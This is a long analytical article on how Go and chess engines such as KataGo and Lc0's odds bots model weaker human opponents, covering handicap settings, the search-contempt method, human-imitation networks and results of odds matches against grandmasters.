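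They carry over to human opponents at least in part. Before this training, KataGo usually opened high-handicap games by invading all four corners at the 3-3 point, three lines from each edge. This normally gives the invader a small, safe territory and settles the corner at once. The new networks stopped doing this in handicap games, although they still favored the 3-3 point in even games. lightvector guessed that the invasion makes the game too easy for a weaker opponent and settles things too fast, which is much the same reason a human teacher would give.

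He put the new version on an online Go server for anyone to play. In one game he posted, the human, playing Black, took seven stones. One reader, who thought Black was the better player of the two of them, saw no horrible blunders, only points lost slowly through inefficient moves. Another reader found two blunders, at moves 106 and 108. Several people admired the new style, but nobody in the discussion reported win rates with and without the setting. The change in KataGo's openings is therefore better documented than any gain in strength.

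### The setting and its defaults

Version 1.3 introduced the playout doubling advantage in January 2020, according to the release notes in KataGo's *Bigger board sizes (just for fun)*. Its value is the number of doublings. At +1, KataGo plays as if it had twice as many playouts as the opponent, and at +3 as if it had eight times as many, the largest ratio used in training. Negative values mean KataGo is the weaker side. The configuration file *gtp_example.cfg* allows values from −3 to +3, with 0 as the default.

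If a user leaves this setting at 0, KataGo still adjusts its play in handicap games, because a separate automatic version is on by default. The automatic version treats the stones or komi as a sign that one side is stronger and sets the advantage accordingly. Since March 2020, it has also made KataGo play more solidly when KataGo receives the stones. The developers called their scaling "probably still far from optimal" and expected better results from tuning it to a particular opponent and time limit.

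The automatic version has a parameter of 0.045, which its name identifies as a cap for each point of the opponent's lead. With two stones and a lead of 18.5 points, the cap would be

0.045 × 18.5 ≈ 0.83 doublings,

or about 1.8 times the opponent's playouts. That is a modest difference. It also means that the mode must have been switched off on purpose if, as Nate Morse believes, KataGo played Shin Jin-seo without it in July 2026. The win probabilities on the screen cannot settle the question, since the automatic version affects KataGo's play and not its analysis.

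Two other options in the file deal with openings. One biases KataGo slightly against repeating the same joseki in every corner in handicap games. The other, which is off by default, makes it avoid one particular joseki. Its name, avoidMYTDaggerHack, evidently refers to Mi Yuting's flying dagger, the flying knife that Shin memorised. KataGo's developer added it in 2020 because the networks of the time sometimes misplayed the sequence, and to get more varied games against other engines. If someone had known to turn it on, it could also have kept KataGo out of the opening Shin had prepared.

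### A weaker KataGo is not a human

Wu regards all this as a minor part of KataGo's training. The weaker side in those games is still KataGo, which he has rated "high dan++" with few playouts, meaning at least as good as very strong amateurs. It uses the same network as the stronger side, with the same estimates of which moves are worth considering and which positions are good, but calculates less.

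Tests by users suggest that the difference is small when measured in handicap stones. In the forum discussion *KataGo V1.3* (2020), one user reported that doubling the playouts won 80–90% of games against the same network, so eight times the playouts should win almost every even game. But in *KataGo : How many stones ?*, another discussion from 2020, KataGo with 35 playouts a move and a three-stone handicap beat KataGo with a limit of 8,000 by six games to four. Three stones were enough to make up for a more than 200-fold difference in playouts, or nearly eight doublings. Ten games are not many, and extra playouts probably matter most when there are few of them. Still, the three doublings in KataGo's training look like a difference of perhaps one or two stones, far fewer than the nine an amateur might take.

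The handicap mode models the wrong kind of weakness as well as the wrong amount. People often misjudge a position that they have calculated correctly, and they share habits and blind spots that KataGo at low playouts does not have. Shin may be the clearest example. If Morse is right that Shin calculated better than KataGo in their match but judged positions worse, the handicap mode would have modeled the opposite on both counts.

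Wu, who designed this training, thinks that even with it KataGo plays too "honestly" against weaker people. He believes that professionals and top amateurs are better than KataGo at giving more than six stones to much weaker players, even though KataGo would beat them in an even game. He says that this is an impression from watching games and that he has no hard data. Nobody seems to have tested it. A simple test would be to have the same group of amateurs take eight stones from a professional and from KataGo, without knowing which was which.

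Wu would start building a strong engine for handicap games against people with a better model of human play, learned from the millions of games available online. KataGo has had part of this since July 2024, when version 1.15 added a human-imitation network. The release notes up to KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) describe how to use the network for analysis and for playing in a human style. One configuration combines it with search and may be slightly stronger than any person. The notes list no change to the handicap mode, which still prepares KataGo for an opponent that thinks like KataGo but has less time.

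## Why can more calculation make an engine weaker against people?

A longer search normally makes an engine play better in an even game, but it can make the engine play worse when it gives large odds. In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) tested Lc0 at queen odds against one fixed opponent and varied how many nodes Lc0 searched per move. Lc0 won 23.43% of its games with 100 nodes and 35.25% with 800, but only 25.40% with 20,000.

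The volunteers who run Lc0's odds bots on Lichess had run into the same problem. They limited the search to about 800 nodes at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds, so the bots calculated least when they were furthest behind. Larry Kaufman, who hosts and tunes these bots, explained the limits in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (January 2025), written after the American grandmaster played the bot. He wrote that a deeper search "just convinces the engine that everything is hopeless", and that it then picks the move that would last longest against an engine like Stockfish. The bot spent about a second on each move, while Benjamin played at a slow tournament time limit. When a reader complained that this amounted to time odds as well as knight odds, Kaufman replied that more time would have hurt the bot.

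The node limit was in effect a crude opponent model. Kaufman wanted the bot to calculate only a little further ahead than the human, so that it would still try moves that a better player would refute. After a poor first day against Benjamin, the team raised the limit to 30,000, reasoning that a player with so much time would see more than they had assumed. The bot won the rest of the match by one game, which Kaufman said could have been luck. But the limit applied to both sides of the search, so using it to model a weaker opponent also made the engine calculate its own moves less well.

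### How a longer search gives up on a trap

AlphaZero-style engines choose which move to explore with a formula called PUCT. At each position *s* on the way down the tree, the search follows the move *a* with the highest total of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* · *P*(*s*, *a*) · √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*)).

*N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and *N*(*s*) is the total for all moves from that position. *P*(*s*, *a*) is the probability the network's policy assigns to the move. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the average value of the positions the move has led to, from the point of view of the player making it. The constant *c* sets how much the search explores.

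An invented tree shows what happens to a trap. The engine is losing and has a solid move that wins 20% of the time. It can also set a trap, to which the opponent has two replies:

- The natural reply has a policy probability of 0.8 and leaves the engine with a 70% chance of winning, so its *Q* for the opponent is 0.30.
- The refutation has a policy probability of 0.2 and leaves the engine with 5%, so its *Q* for the opponent is 0.95.

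Let *c* be 1, and let an untried move have a *Q* of 0. The first visit goes to the natural reply because the policy prefers it. After seven visits, all to that reply, the totals are

natural: 0.30 + 0.8 × √7 / 8 ≈ 0.565

refutation: 0 + 0.2 × √7 / 1 ≈ 0.529.

The eighth visit therefore also goes to the natural reply. After that, the natural reply's total falls to 0.551 and the refutation's rises to 0.566, so the search tries the refutation for the first time. This visit shows how good the move is and raises its total to 1.25, and nearly every later visit goes to the refutation.

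| Visits after the trap | To the natural reply | To the refutation | Engine's average chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 70% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 57% |
| 20 | 8 | 12 | 31% |
| 35 | 8 | 27 | 20% |
| 100 | 11 | 89 | 12% |

The trap looks better than the solid move until the search has visited the trap about 35 times. If the policy gives the two moves equal probability, the trap receives about 24 of the first 40 playouts but only about 64 of the first 200. The engine therefore sets the trap with 40 playouts but plays the solid move with 200.

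The longer search correctly finds the best move against an opponent who always sees the refutation. But against a person who sees it one time in five, the trap is the better move, winning 57% of games, and the engine abandons it when given 200 playouts. At queen odds almost every useful move is a trap of this kind, which is why longer search starts to weaken the engine's play against people so early.

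### Freezing the opponent's replies

In the discussion of the Benjamin match, forum member Uri Blass objected that the search was wrong. He wrote that a correct search would give each of the opponent's moves a probability and calculate the expected result, which is the expectimax rule. Kaufman agreed but said that nobody had found a better search for odds games. Later that day, another member posted a link to Joshi's code.

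Search-contempt treats the two sides differently. At positions where the engine is to move, it uses PUCT throughout. At positions where the opponent is to move, it uses PUCT only until the replies have had a set number of visits, *L*. It then records how many visits each reply received, *N*_L(*s*, *a*), and never updates that record. On every later visit it picks a reply at random, with probability

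*N*_L(*s*, *a*) / *L*.

Joshi calls this second stage Thompson sampling. Each position has its own visit count, so the search still uses the ordinary rule at an opponent's position deep in the tree if that position has fewer than *L* visits. If *L* is infinite, the method becomes ordinary search.

Suppose *L* is 10 in the invented tree. The first ten visits go as before, eight to the natural reply and two to the refutation, and the search then keeps that 80/20 split. The trap's average stays near 57% however long the search continues, and the trap receives about 183 of the first 200 playouts instead of 64.

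The extra playouts also go to more useful positions. With ordinary search, 89 of the first 100 visits after the trap examine the refutation, which this opponent will usually miss. With search-contempt, about 80 examine the natural reply, after which the engine needs to find its best continuation. The tree above gives each reply a fixed value, but in a real game the engine's chances after the natural reply would improve as it calculated its follow-up more accurately. Extra calculation can therefore strengthen the engine without strengthening the imagined opponent.

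The limit works as a setting for the opponent's skill. In this tree, a limit of 10 represents someone who finds the refutation 20% of the time. A limit of 20 raises that to 60%, and a limit of 35 raises it to 77%, where the trap stops being worthwhile. *Search-contempt implementation of Leela Chess Zero*, Joshi's instructions for the code, published under the name amjshl, describes the limit as the most nodes that the opponent searches. It recommends a higher limit for stronger opponents and suggests 28 for queen odds. *LeelaQueenOdds*, notune's page for the bot's network, recommends a limit of 40 with a total of 15,000 nodes when Lc0 plays White, and 32 with 12,000 when it plays Black.

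The replies come from the engine's own network after a search of only 40 nodes, which isn't how a person chooses a move. They resemble human replies only as far as the network's play resembles human play. The odds networks have an advantage here because their training includes games against imitations of people.

### How much stronger is it?

Joshi's queen-odds test compares both methods at the same node counts. The last column converts each gain to Elo, treating the win percentages as expected scores.

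| Nodes per move | Ordinary search | Search-contempt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.43% | 36.76% | About 110 Elo |
| 800 | 35.25% | 57.81% | About 160 Elo |
| 20,000 | 25.40% | 81.73% | About 450 Elo |

With search-contempt, each increase in nodes helped. But Joshi does not identify the fixed opponent or give the number of games, the error bars or the freeze limit. It is also unclear how draws count towards the percentages.

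The unreported number of games matters most for judging the drop in ordinary search's score. Joshi's other experiments used 100 games for each setting. If this one did too, the fall from 35.25% to 25.40% would be about one and a half standard errors, which could easily be chance. With 400 games, it would be about three. The advantage of search-contempt at 20,000 nodes is so large that even 100 games would be plenty to show it.

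Kaufman's team found a similar peak at a different handicap, which makes the drop more credible. The team tested knight odds against networks trained to play like grandmasters in fast games, and a limit of 15,000 nodes worked best. It chose 20,000 because it thought erring high was safer than erring low. Against people, 30,000 seemed even better, and Kaufman did not know why. So the peak seems real, but the tests against networks did not establish exactly where it is for people.

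Search-contempt went live on the four main odds bots in late February 2025. Kaufman (2025), in *Major upgrade to Leela Odds Bots*, reported substantial gains against other bots at all four handicaps but said the effect on humans was not yet known. Joshi's April paper puts the gain against humans at about 150 Elo, enough to turn an even match into a 70% score. An earlier draft that amjshl posted in *Search-contempt* gives a range of 100 to 200, and notune gives 200 without saying whether the opponents were people. None of the three explains how they arrived at their figure.

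The gain online also looks small beside the one in the test. The fairest comparison in the test, with each method at its best node count, is 35.25% against 81.73%, a gain of about 370 Elo. Perhaps the fixed opponent was unusually easy to trap, or the settings suited it better than they suited people. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, says imitation bots and humans of the same strength get similar results when receiving odds. If so, a test against a human-like opponent should have predicted the online gain better, but Joshi's opponent may not have been human-like.

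The bots do seem to have kept benefiting from extra calculation. In June 2025 Kaufman moved the rook- and knight-odds bots to a faster graphics card and raised their maximum nodes by 50%. He thought they played even better, though he gave no figures. They still move quickly. In a blitz challenge described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), the bot giving a queen for a knight averaged between one and two seconds a move.

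### The price of a weak imagined opponent

Joshi also had Lc0 play itself from the normal starting position, with 1,000 nodes a move. About 95% of the games were draws with ordinary search, but only about 42% were with a freeze limit of 5. The method's drawback is that each side assumed the other would overlook things, so both took risks that would fail against a better defence.

In one of these games, White had a roughly level position and could have kept it level with a rook move. With a limit of 5, the engine pushed a pawn instead. Its network valued the resulting position at 0.004 for White, on the scale from −1 to +1, but a longer search valued it at −0.82. White had moved into an almost lost position because an opponent who searched five nodes would not notice.

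The odds bots blunder too. One player, writing as M ANSARI, complained that the queen-odds bot sometimes made one-move blunders straight out of the opening. Kaufman (2025), in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, thought the cause was probably the 40-node limit for the opponent, which was his estimate of a fair opponent's level at those odds. He wrote that the bot has to assume rather weak play to win without a queen.

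The invented tree shows how a low limit can do this. With *L* at 8 instead of 10, the search freezes just before it first tries the refutation. The refutation's recorded count is zero, so its probability is zero on every later visit. Even after a million playouts, the engine would value the trap at 70% and would play it against someone certain to see the refutation.

Some blunders are harder to explain this way. In August 2025, Restrepo posted a one-minute game (*I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*) in which the queen-odds bot moved a bishop to a square where a pawn could simply take it. Even a short search should consider such an obvious capture. Kaufman replied that the cause could be a bug in search-contempt, another bug or a flaw in the network. The team could rarely reproduce such moves, and its tests, which select whatever scores best, would not detect a fault that appears in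 one game in a thousand.

### Later versions

The developers have since tried several ways to reduce the blunders while keeping the traps. In August 2025, Joshi submitted a new version of the code to the main Lc0 project. It adds a temperature that changes the frozen proportions and might reduce blunders, though the recommended setting is the default of 1 (amjshl, 2025). If this works like the temperature AlphaZero uses when choosing moves in training, a value of 2 would replace each count by its square root. The eight visits and two visits in the example would become weights of 2.83 and 1.41, and the imagined opponent would find the refutation a third of the time instead of a fifth, but it would still never choose a reply with no visits.

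A more direct remedy is to keep some ordinary search running. By December 2025, when Kaufman listed the bots' improvements in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, the bots were using a variable form of search-contempt. Its developer, Kolby Mcgowan, explained in the same discussion that the search now splits its nodes. One share follows PUCT, to catch most of the blunders that a low limit causes. The other share, which grows as the search goes on, still samples from the frozen replies. In the example with *L* at 8, the PUCT share would soon find the refutation that the frozen share could never visit.

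This brings back some of the original problem. Mcgowan says that the search "eventually refutes itself" and stops trying for tricks, which doesn't fit Joshi's claim that more nodes always help. The likely reason is the ordinary share of the search, which keeps finding refutations for as long as it runs. Mcgowan would like to try a method from research on attacking KataGo, in which the imitation of the human would run its own search at each of its turns, without access to what the engine's main search had found.

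Another change makes the total number of nodes depend on the position. In January 2025, Kaufman suggested that the bots search more once they were no longer losing, and a developer known as Borg added this late that year. An engine that has won back its queen no longer depends on the opponent missing a refutation, so a deeper search can't make every move look hopeless. Instead, it helps the engine find the accurate moves it needs to keep what it has gained. Kaufman did not report separate results for this change or for the split search.

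All these versions assume one level of opponent for each handicap. Blass (2025), in *Does Leela Odds bots know to play in a different way*, asked whether the bots adjust to the time limit. Another member answered with a comment, apparently Kaufman's, that they consider neither the clock nor the opponent. A limit of 40 therefore stands for the same opponent whether the person has ten seconds or ten minutes left. At queen odds, the assumed level might match a grandmaster in bullet, an international master in blitz or a player one title lower in rapid. Blass suspected that these players would score equally against the bot but make different mistakes, with more one-move blunders in fast games and more errors of judgement in slow ones. Kaufman replied that the team could train a separate network for each time limit, but that the benefit would not justify the work.

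## How well do engines trained against imitation humans play real people?

Search-contempt takes the opponent's replies from the engine's own network. In Lc0's odds bots, that network has trained on games against human-imitation networks.

### Networks that predict human moves

A human-imitation network trains on positions from people's games and learns to give a high probability to the move the person chose. Common mistakes therefore get high probabilities too. Maia, the best-known series for chess, began in 2020 with a separate network for each range of ratings, according to *Matilda* (2026), a study of search guided by human play. Maia-2 replaced these with a single network that receives the position and both players' rating categories. Jiao and colleagues count 11 categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. Maia-3 uses the ratings themselves instead of categories, and receives the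 previous seven positions as well as the current one.

*Chessformer* compares the networks on 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games. Each network is scored by how often the move it rated most likely was the one the person played. Allie is a rival design that takes a game as input in the form of a list of moves.

| Network | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Original Maia | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
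| Allie, with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

No network could predict human moves with close to 100% accuracy, because a player does not always choose the same move in the same position, as *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out.

A network can predict moves well and still play at the wrong strength. If 60% of club players find the right move in a position and the other 40% divide equally among four blunders, a network that always plays its most likely move will never blunder there. To blunder as often as the players, it would have to choose moves at random in proportion to their probabilities. *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot* (Marcus, 2026) reports that a newer version of Allie scored 99 out of 100 for predicting moves but only 48 for matching the strength of players at each rating. Maia-3 scored 85 and 56, and Marcus found that it played too strongly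 at low ratings. He was comparing both with his own network, so his choice of measures may favour it.

Accuracy tests also commonly exclude the opening, where players may be repeating prepared moves, and moves made in severe time trouble (*UniMaia*, 2026), though both matter in games against people. Maia-3 was trained only on blitz games, leaving out the moves after a player's clock first fell below 30 seconds. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes a network of the same size that does receive information about time. It predicted 1.34 percentage points more moves correctly than Maia-3 overall and 4.92 points more in the worst time trouble. Shuffling the time information between positions removed 4.3 of those 4.92 points. This suggests that the clock accounts for most of the gain, though false clock readings may reduce accuracy more than having none.

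Some networks imitate one person. *Matilda* reports that retraining Maia on a single player's games raised its accuracy by four to five percentage points, but only with at least 5,000 games. With about 1,000, the ordinary Maia was often better. Maia4All, the system in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, starts from a set of prototype players and needs only about 20 games from a new player. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), retraining Maia-2 on individual players improved its average accuracy by only 0.5%. That average could hide a large gain in the few positions where a player has a firm habit, which are the positions an engine would benefit most from reaching.

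### How an odds network learns

The Lc0 volunteers began with an existing strong network. They had the contempt version of Lc0 give knight odds to an engine that imitated strong human players, then trained the network further on those games (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). Kaufman says each odds network has needed between 100,000 and 500,000 games, and starting from scratch would take millions. The first imitation opponents included the networks Maia 1900 and Maia 2200, and the volunteers later trained their own.

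The strong engine and the imitation human never switch colours in these games. If White is missing the queen, White is always the engine. The network therefore learns different things for each colour, as developer Kolby Mcgowan explains in the same discussion. It learns how to play without a queen from White's moves and how people reply from Black's. The colour to move substitutes for an input that marks the player as human.

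In the trap from the section on search, the policy gave the natural reply a probability of 0.8 and the refutation 0.2. An ordinary network that had learned the refutation would give it most of the probability. But if the imitation human plays the refutation only one time in five, training on its games pushes that probability towards 0.2. The search then starts with the human distribution of replies, and search-contempt can keep the search close to that distribution.

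An ordinary network gives the starting position without a queen a value close to −1. If White wins about half the training games, that value moves towards 0, away from the flat part of the win-probability curve.

According to Kaufman, these networks were much stronger than an ordinary network with contempt. Some of the improvement also applies against engines. A forum member suggested that the odds bots' tricks would probably work less well against other engines. Kaufman replied that avoiding equal exchanges is right against any opponent, since it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. He thought the bots' advantage over normal engines at giving odds was probably smaller when the opponent was a traditional engine than when it was a human-like one, but still clear. One could measure how much the imitation adds by training another network against a weakened engine and testing both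 networks against people.

### Knight odds against grandmasters

The table lists matches at knight odds. A time limit of 3+2 means three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds per move. In practice, the limit constrains only the human, because the Leela bots move within a second or two.

| Human opponent | Engine | Time limit | Engine's wins, draws and losses | Engine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
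| Grandmasters in three matches | Komodo Dragon | 15+10 | 3, 8, 10 | 33% |
| David Navara, March 2024 | Lc0 with contempt | Mostly 3+2 | 2, 2, 6 | 30% |
| Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | Lc0 odds network | 15+10 | 14, 2, 2 | 83% |
| Awonder Liang, December 2024 | Lc0 odds network | Mostly 3+2 | 6, 7, 1 | 68% |
| Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | Lc0 odds network | 60+30 | 1, 5, 2 | 44% |
| Fabiano Caruana, January 2025 | Lc0 odds network | 3+2 | 8, 1, 0 | 94% |
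| Hikaru Nakamura, May 2025 | Lc0 odds network | 3+2 | 13, 2, 1 | 88% |

Komodo Dragon was the strongest earlier engine at these odds. Marcogio9 calls its combined result the best until then at that time limit. No grandmaster had lost an official match under those conditions, though Lenderman scored only three points out of 18 in an unofficial one.

The best evidence for the new training comes from comparing Navara with Liang, who had almost the same rating. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives their 3+2 results separately. Navara scored 4.5 points in six games against the contempt version, and Liang scored 2 in ten against the new odds network. By the Elo formula, Navara performed about 190 points better than the contempt version, and Liang about 240 points worse than the odds network, a difference of about 430 points. The samples are tiny, and Navara had prepared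 unusually well. But other leading grandmasters who played the odds network at 3+2 got results similar to Liang's.

Benjamin, whose rating was more than 200 points below Liang's, won his match because he had an hour for each game. His two wins came in the first two games. Kaufman reported that the bot struggled without its queen's-side knight and scored evenly without its king's-side one. The day after Benjamin's match ended, Caruana, then second in the world rankings, lost 8.5 to 0.5 over nine blitz games.

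Nakamura, then ranked second, lost by 14 to 2, as McShane (2025) reported in *Man and machine* in The Spectator. He had intended to play three games but kept going in the hope of a second win, which he didn't get. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, reported that players in the world's top 50 had previously scored 4% in 80 games against the same version of the engine, with no wins. Kaufman thought that Nakamura would need a time control of about 10+5 for an even match at knight odds.

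### Rook odds in blitz and classical chess

Nakamura also lost at rook odds in the summer of 2025, again at 3+2. The bot won seven games, drew five and lost two. He did better than at knight odds, but by less than he had expected. By the Elo formula, the larger handicap was worth about 210 rating points to him, partly because he had White in eight of the 14 games. The usual scale puts a rook two points above a knight. From the bots' results, Kaufman estimates that the difference at the start of a game is only about one point, with a knight worth 3, a bishop 3.5, a rook 4 and a queen 8. He regards the conventional numbers as endgame values.

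Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes a serious test in slow games on 29 November 2025. The bots played 38 games against 19 strong players, with 90 minutes a game plus 30 seconds a move. The players met in a Jerusalem chess club, mostly played on real boards and could win prize money. In the 31 games at rook odds, the bot won 18, drew eight and lost five, though it ran on a home computer and played up to 12 opponents at once.

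A player's performance rating is the rating at which the Elo formula would predict their actual score. The team used performance ratings to compare Jerusalem with the bot's blitz games against leading grandmasters.

| Rook-odds games | Average human rating | Bot's wins, draws and losses | Bot's performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-50 players, mostly at 3+2 | 2714 | 39, 11, 9 | 2909 |
| Jerusalem, 90+30 | 2166 | 18, 8, 5 | 2321 |

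The difference is almost 600 points. Kaufman normally expects people to play about 500 points worse in such fast games, and concludes that odds widen the gap. But the two groups also differed by about 550 rating points, and the bot's performance rating tends to rise with the strength of its opponents. In Jerusalem, its performance rating was 2417 in 17 games against titled players, and works out to about 2200 in the other 14. Some of the apparent effect of time may therefore come from differences between the players. In addition, 12 of the 17 people who took rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players often improve faster than their ratings rise.

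The human wins in Jerusalem required very accurate play. Lichess gives each player an accuracy percentage based on Stockfish's evaluations, and everyone who won with the extra rook scored at least 97%. Some players lost with 90% to 92%. The winners mostly exchanged pieces until they reached a winning endgame, the strategy titotal had used against Stockfish. In the games the bot won, the humans rarely made obvious blunders. The bot gradually won back part of the rook's value, one serious human mistake made the game close, and smaller mistakes then decided it.

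The team estimates from these games that a classical match at rook odds would be fair for a human rated about 2400, the level of an international master. At knight odds, the estimate is about 2600, the level of a strong grandmaster. With half the time, the human would need to be rated about 100 points higher in each case.

### A queen for a knight

In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to make a winning score over 30 consecutive blitz games against LeelaQueenForKnight. The bot starts without its queen and the human without a knight. It had no network of its own and used one trained for rook odds.

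The players began with three minutes a game and no extra time per move. After 300 games the bot had scored over 86%, according to Leela Chess Zero, and Kaufman added one second per move. Masters and grandmasters then played more than 400 games. Jeffery Xiong, who has an international blitz rating above 2700, lost more games than he won on his first day but went on to win the prize, 20 to 14. The next-best player, the international master Felix Xie, scored 25 to 32, and nobody else came close.

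When a prize goes to the first success and many people can try repeatedly, a lucky run may well win it. Someone whose true win rate is 45%, with no draws, has about a 23% chance of a winning score over 30 games. Xiong's 59% over 34 games is only about one standard error above an even score. The match shows that a player of his strength can compete with the bot at these odds, even in blitz, but not that he is better than it.

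On average, the humans needed more than 70 moves to win. The bot often closed the position with pawns, which made it hard to make progress without giving material back, so one extra second a move helped a lot. Whittington (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, objected that blitz proves little because people make silly errors at that speed, and asked for games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman agreed that slower games at smaller odds would be more interesting, but said that strong players were harder to recruit for them and cheating was harder to detect. In his view, a strong grandmaster at 3+1 plays about as well as a typical 2200-rated player at 30+10. If so, the blitz results indicate how the bot would do against weaker players with more time.

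On 21 March the team opened another blitz challenge, in which the bot starts without either knight. The team does not seem to have announced a winner.

### Draws the bot should refuse

An odds network trains against one kind of opponent for each handicap, and the values it learns depend on that opponent's strength. According to the team's account of Jerusalem, the bot plays as if its opponent were strong enough to score 50% at the odds. If the opening goes badly, it often allows an early draw by repetition, in which the same position occurs three times. Weaker players accept these draws, while stronger ones play on for a win.

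Suppose the bot expects to score 40% from the current position. A draw by repetition is worth 50%, so it repeats. But if the actual opponent is 200 points weaker than the assumed one, the bot's real expected score is 68% by the Elo formula, and repeating gives up 18 percentage points. If the opponent is 200 points stronger than assumed, the real expected score is about 17%, and the draw gains about 33 percentage points.

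The bot plays as if its opponent were stronger than many of the people it actually faces, which helps to explain why its performance rating is lower against weaker opponents. An ordinary engine makes the same mistake to a greater degree when giving a handicap.

The engine isn't given its opponent's rating, but Lichess has it and could easily supply it. The engine could then adjust the value it assigns to a draw, or at least avoid repeating positions against a player it should beat. Players also found draws fairly easy to get in the queen-for-knight challenge, because the bot would usually allow a repetition while it was still far behind.

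A player can use this habit deliberately. In the discussion of Nakamura's rook-odds match, Pablo Restrepo, whose Lichess rating was 2082, posted three draws against the rook-odds bot at 3+2. He had White in all three, locked the pawns together and moved his pieces back and forth. One game ended in a repetition after 31 moves. In another, the bot manoeuvred behind its pawns until move 125 without finding a way through. Opening the position while a rook down would have been risky against a master, but the risk would probably have been worthwhile against a player with Restrepo's rating. However, he had played thousands of games against the bots, and his results in locked positions are probably much better than his rating suggests.

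The bots also ignore the clock, although in Kaufman's comparison the difference between three minutes and ninety is nearly 600 rating points. The early Maia networks that served as training opponents did not take the clock as an input either, so games against them could not teach a network how people play in time trouble. Games against a clock-aware imitation network now could, but the odds network would also need the human's clock as an input. Otherwise it would learn only an average over players with plenty of time and players with almost none.

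### Preparing for the bot

Navara treated his March 2024 match much as he might have treated one against a person. According to *GM David Navara* (Sadler, 2024), he played through more than 250 of the bot's games by hand and chose a solid way to develop his pieces that he could use in every game. The five rules he set himself were to keep the king safe, exchange queens when possible, keep the position simple and quiet, avoid permanent weaknesses and watch the clock. After winning the first two games easily at 5+3, he reduced his own time to give the bot a better chance. Both of his losses came after that, when he was short of time.

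A player can also prepare a specific opening. In *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, the Lichess player ArnieChipmunk wanted to beat the bot when it started without its queen's-side knight. He noticed that the knight-odds bot, unlike the queen- and rook-odds bots, often follows standard opening theory. Following theory suits the bot in closed positions but is risky in sharp ones. He chose the Philidor Countergambit, which has a very bad reputation in normal chess and was the subject of an article he published in 2020.

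The plan needed patience because the bot seldom opened with the king's pawn. When it did, it followed the line into the sharpest variation, where Black can sacrifice a rook for an attack. ArnieChipmunk lost several attempts before he won, and in the game he won, he took dozens of moves to convert a rook endgame with three extra pawns.

As with Shin Jin-seo's flying knife, the human knew the position and the engine had no way to detect this. ArnieChipmunk had the further advantage that he could repeat the experiment as often as he liked, losing only time when an attempt failed.

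The team has two partial defences. The first public version, described in Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess*, chose its first six moves with some randomness so that the same opening would not keep recurring. Later versions use an opening book that Kaufman revises based partly on the bot's results against people. Past games can affect later ones through his revisions, but the bot would play the same book against ArnieChipmunk as against someone who had never seen the countergambit.

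Models of individual players could in principle do better. One account on a leaderboard for the queen-odds bot had 3,421 games by May 2025, far more than the roughly 20 that Maia4All needs to model a player. But *Matilda* notes that existing individual models mainly cover club players, whereas the opponents who trouble the bots most are masters. A model trained on a player's ordinary games might also be poor at predicting how they play with an extra queen.

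### What a million online games can show

By 6 December 2025, the odds bots had played just over a million games on Lichess, about 698,000 of them by the queen-odds bot. With this many games, random error is very small, but the averages are hard to interpret because players chose their own handicap, time limit and number of games.

A few people account for many of the games. On the same leaderboard, Restrepo had played 3,421 games and another player 2,538. Such players have learned the bot's habits, and a newcomer with the same rating would probably score less. Players also change the conditions in response to their results. M ANSARI, a forum member who had won a fifth of his approximately 1,400 games, wrote that he had given up on the faster time limits. If others do the same, only people who are good at fast games will keep playing them, and the site's figures will understate how much time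 pressure matters.

Other biases are harder to measure. People may play an unrated game against a bot while tired or distracted, which makes the bot look stronger. Some may cheat by using an engine, which makes the bot look weaker. Kaufman thinks undetected cheating is more likely in slow games, so it could exaggerate how much extra time helps people.

Comparing ratings from different places can also create a false impression of selection effects. Sadler gives a performance rating of 2818 for the contempt version's online games without its queen's-side knight in March 2024. Against Navara, rated 2688, the bot performed at only about 2540. Lichess ratings run higher than international ones, which could explain the gap even if the bot's online opponents weren't careless. In the queen-for-knight challenge, a single set of results gave a performance of 2860 on the Lichess blitz scale and 2582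 on the international one. That difference of 278 points is almost exactly the gap between the bot's online games and its match with Navara.

The Jerusalem event avoided most of these problems because the players were serious, the organisers could rule out cheating and everyone had the same time limit. A larger, similar event in which each person played at both 3+2 and 90+30 would separate the effect of the clock from differences between players. Running the bot there with and without the opponent's rating would also show how many of the early draws come from assuming the wrong strength.

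## When is it safer not to model the opponent?

An odds bot that misjudges its opponent can allow a draw it should avoid, or set a trap that the person sees at once. A standard engine makes no prediction about the person, so nobody can exploit a wrong one. If it could calculate perfectly, it would also be guaranteed at least the best result its position allows against perfect play, whoever the opponent was.

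### The minimax guarantee

The guarantee applies to two-player games in which the players have opposite interests, both see the whole board, and play must end after a limited number of moves. The value of a final position is its result for the engine, and earlier positions are valued by working backwards from there. A position's value is the highest among the positions one move later if the engine is to move, and the lowest if the opponent is to move.

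Let *V* be the value of the starting position, and let the engine always move to the position with the highest value.

- The engine's own moves leave the value unchanged, because a position on its turn is worth exactly as much as the best move available.
- The opponent's moves leave the value unchanged or raise it, because a position on the opponent's turn is worth only as much as the reply that is worst for the engine.
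- The value of the final position is the result of the game. It started at *V* and never fell, so the engine gets at least *V*.

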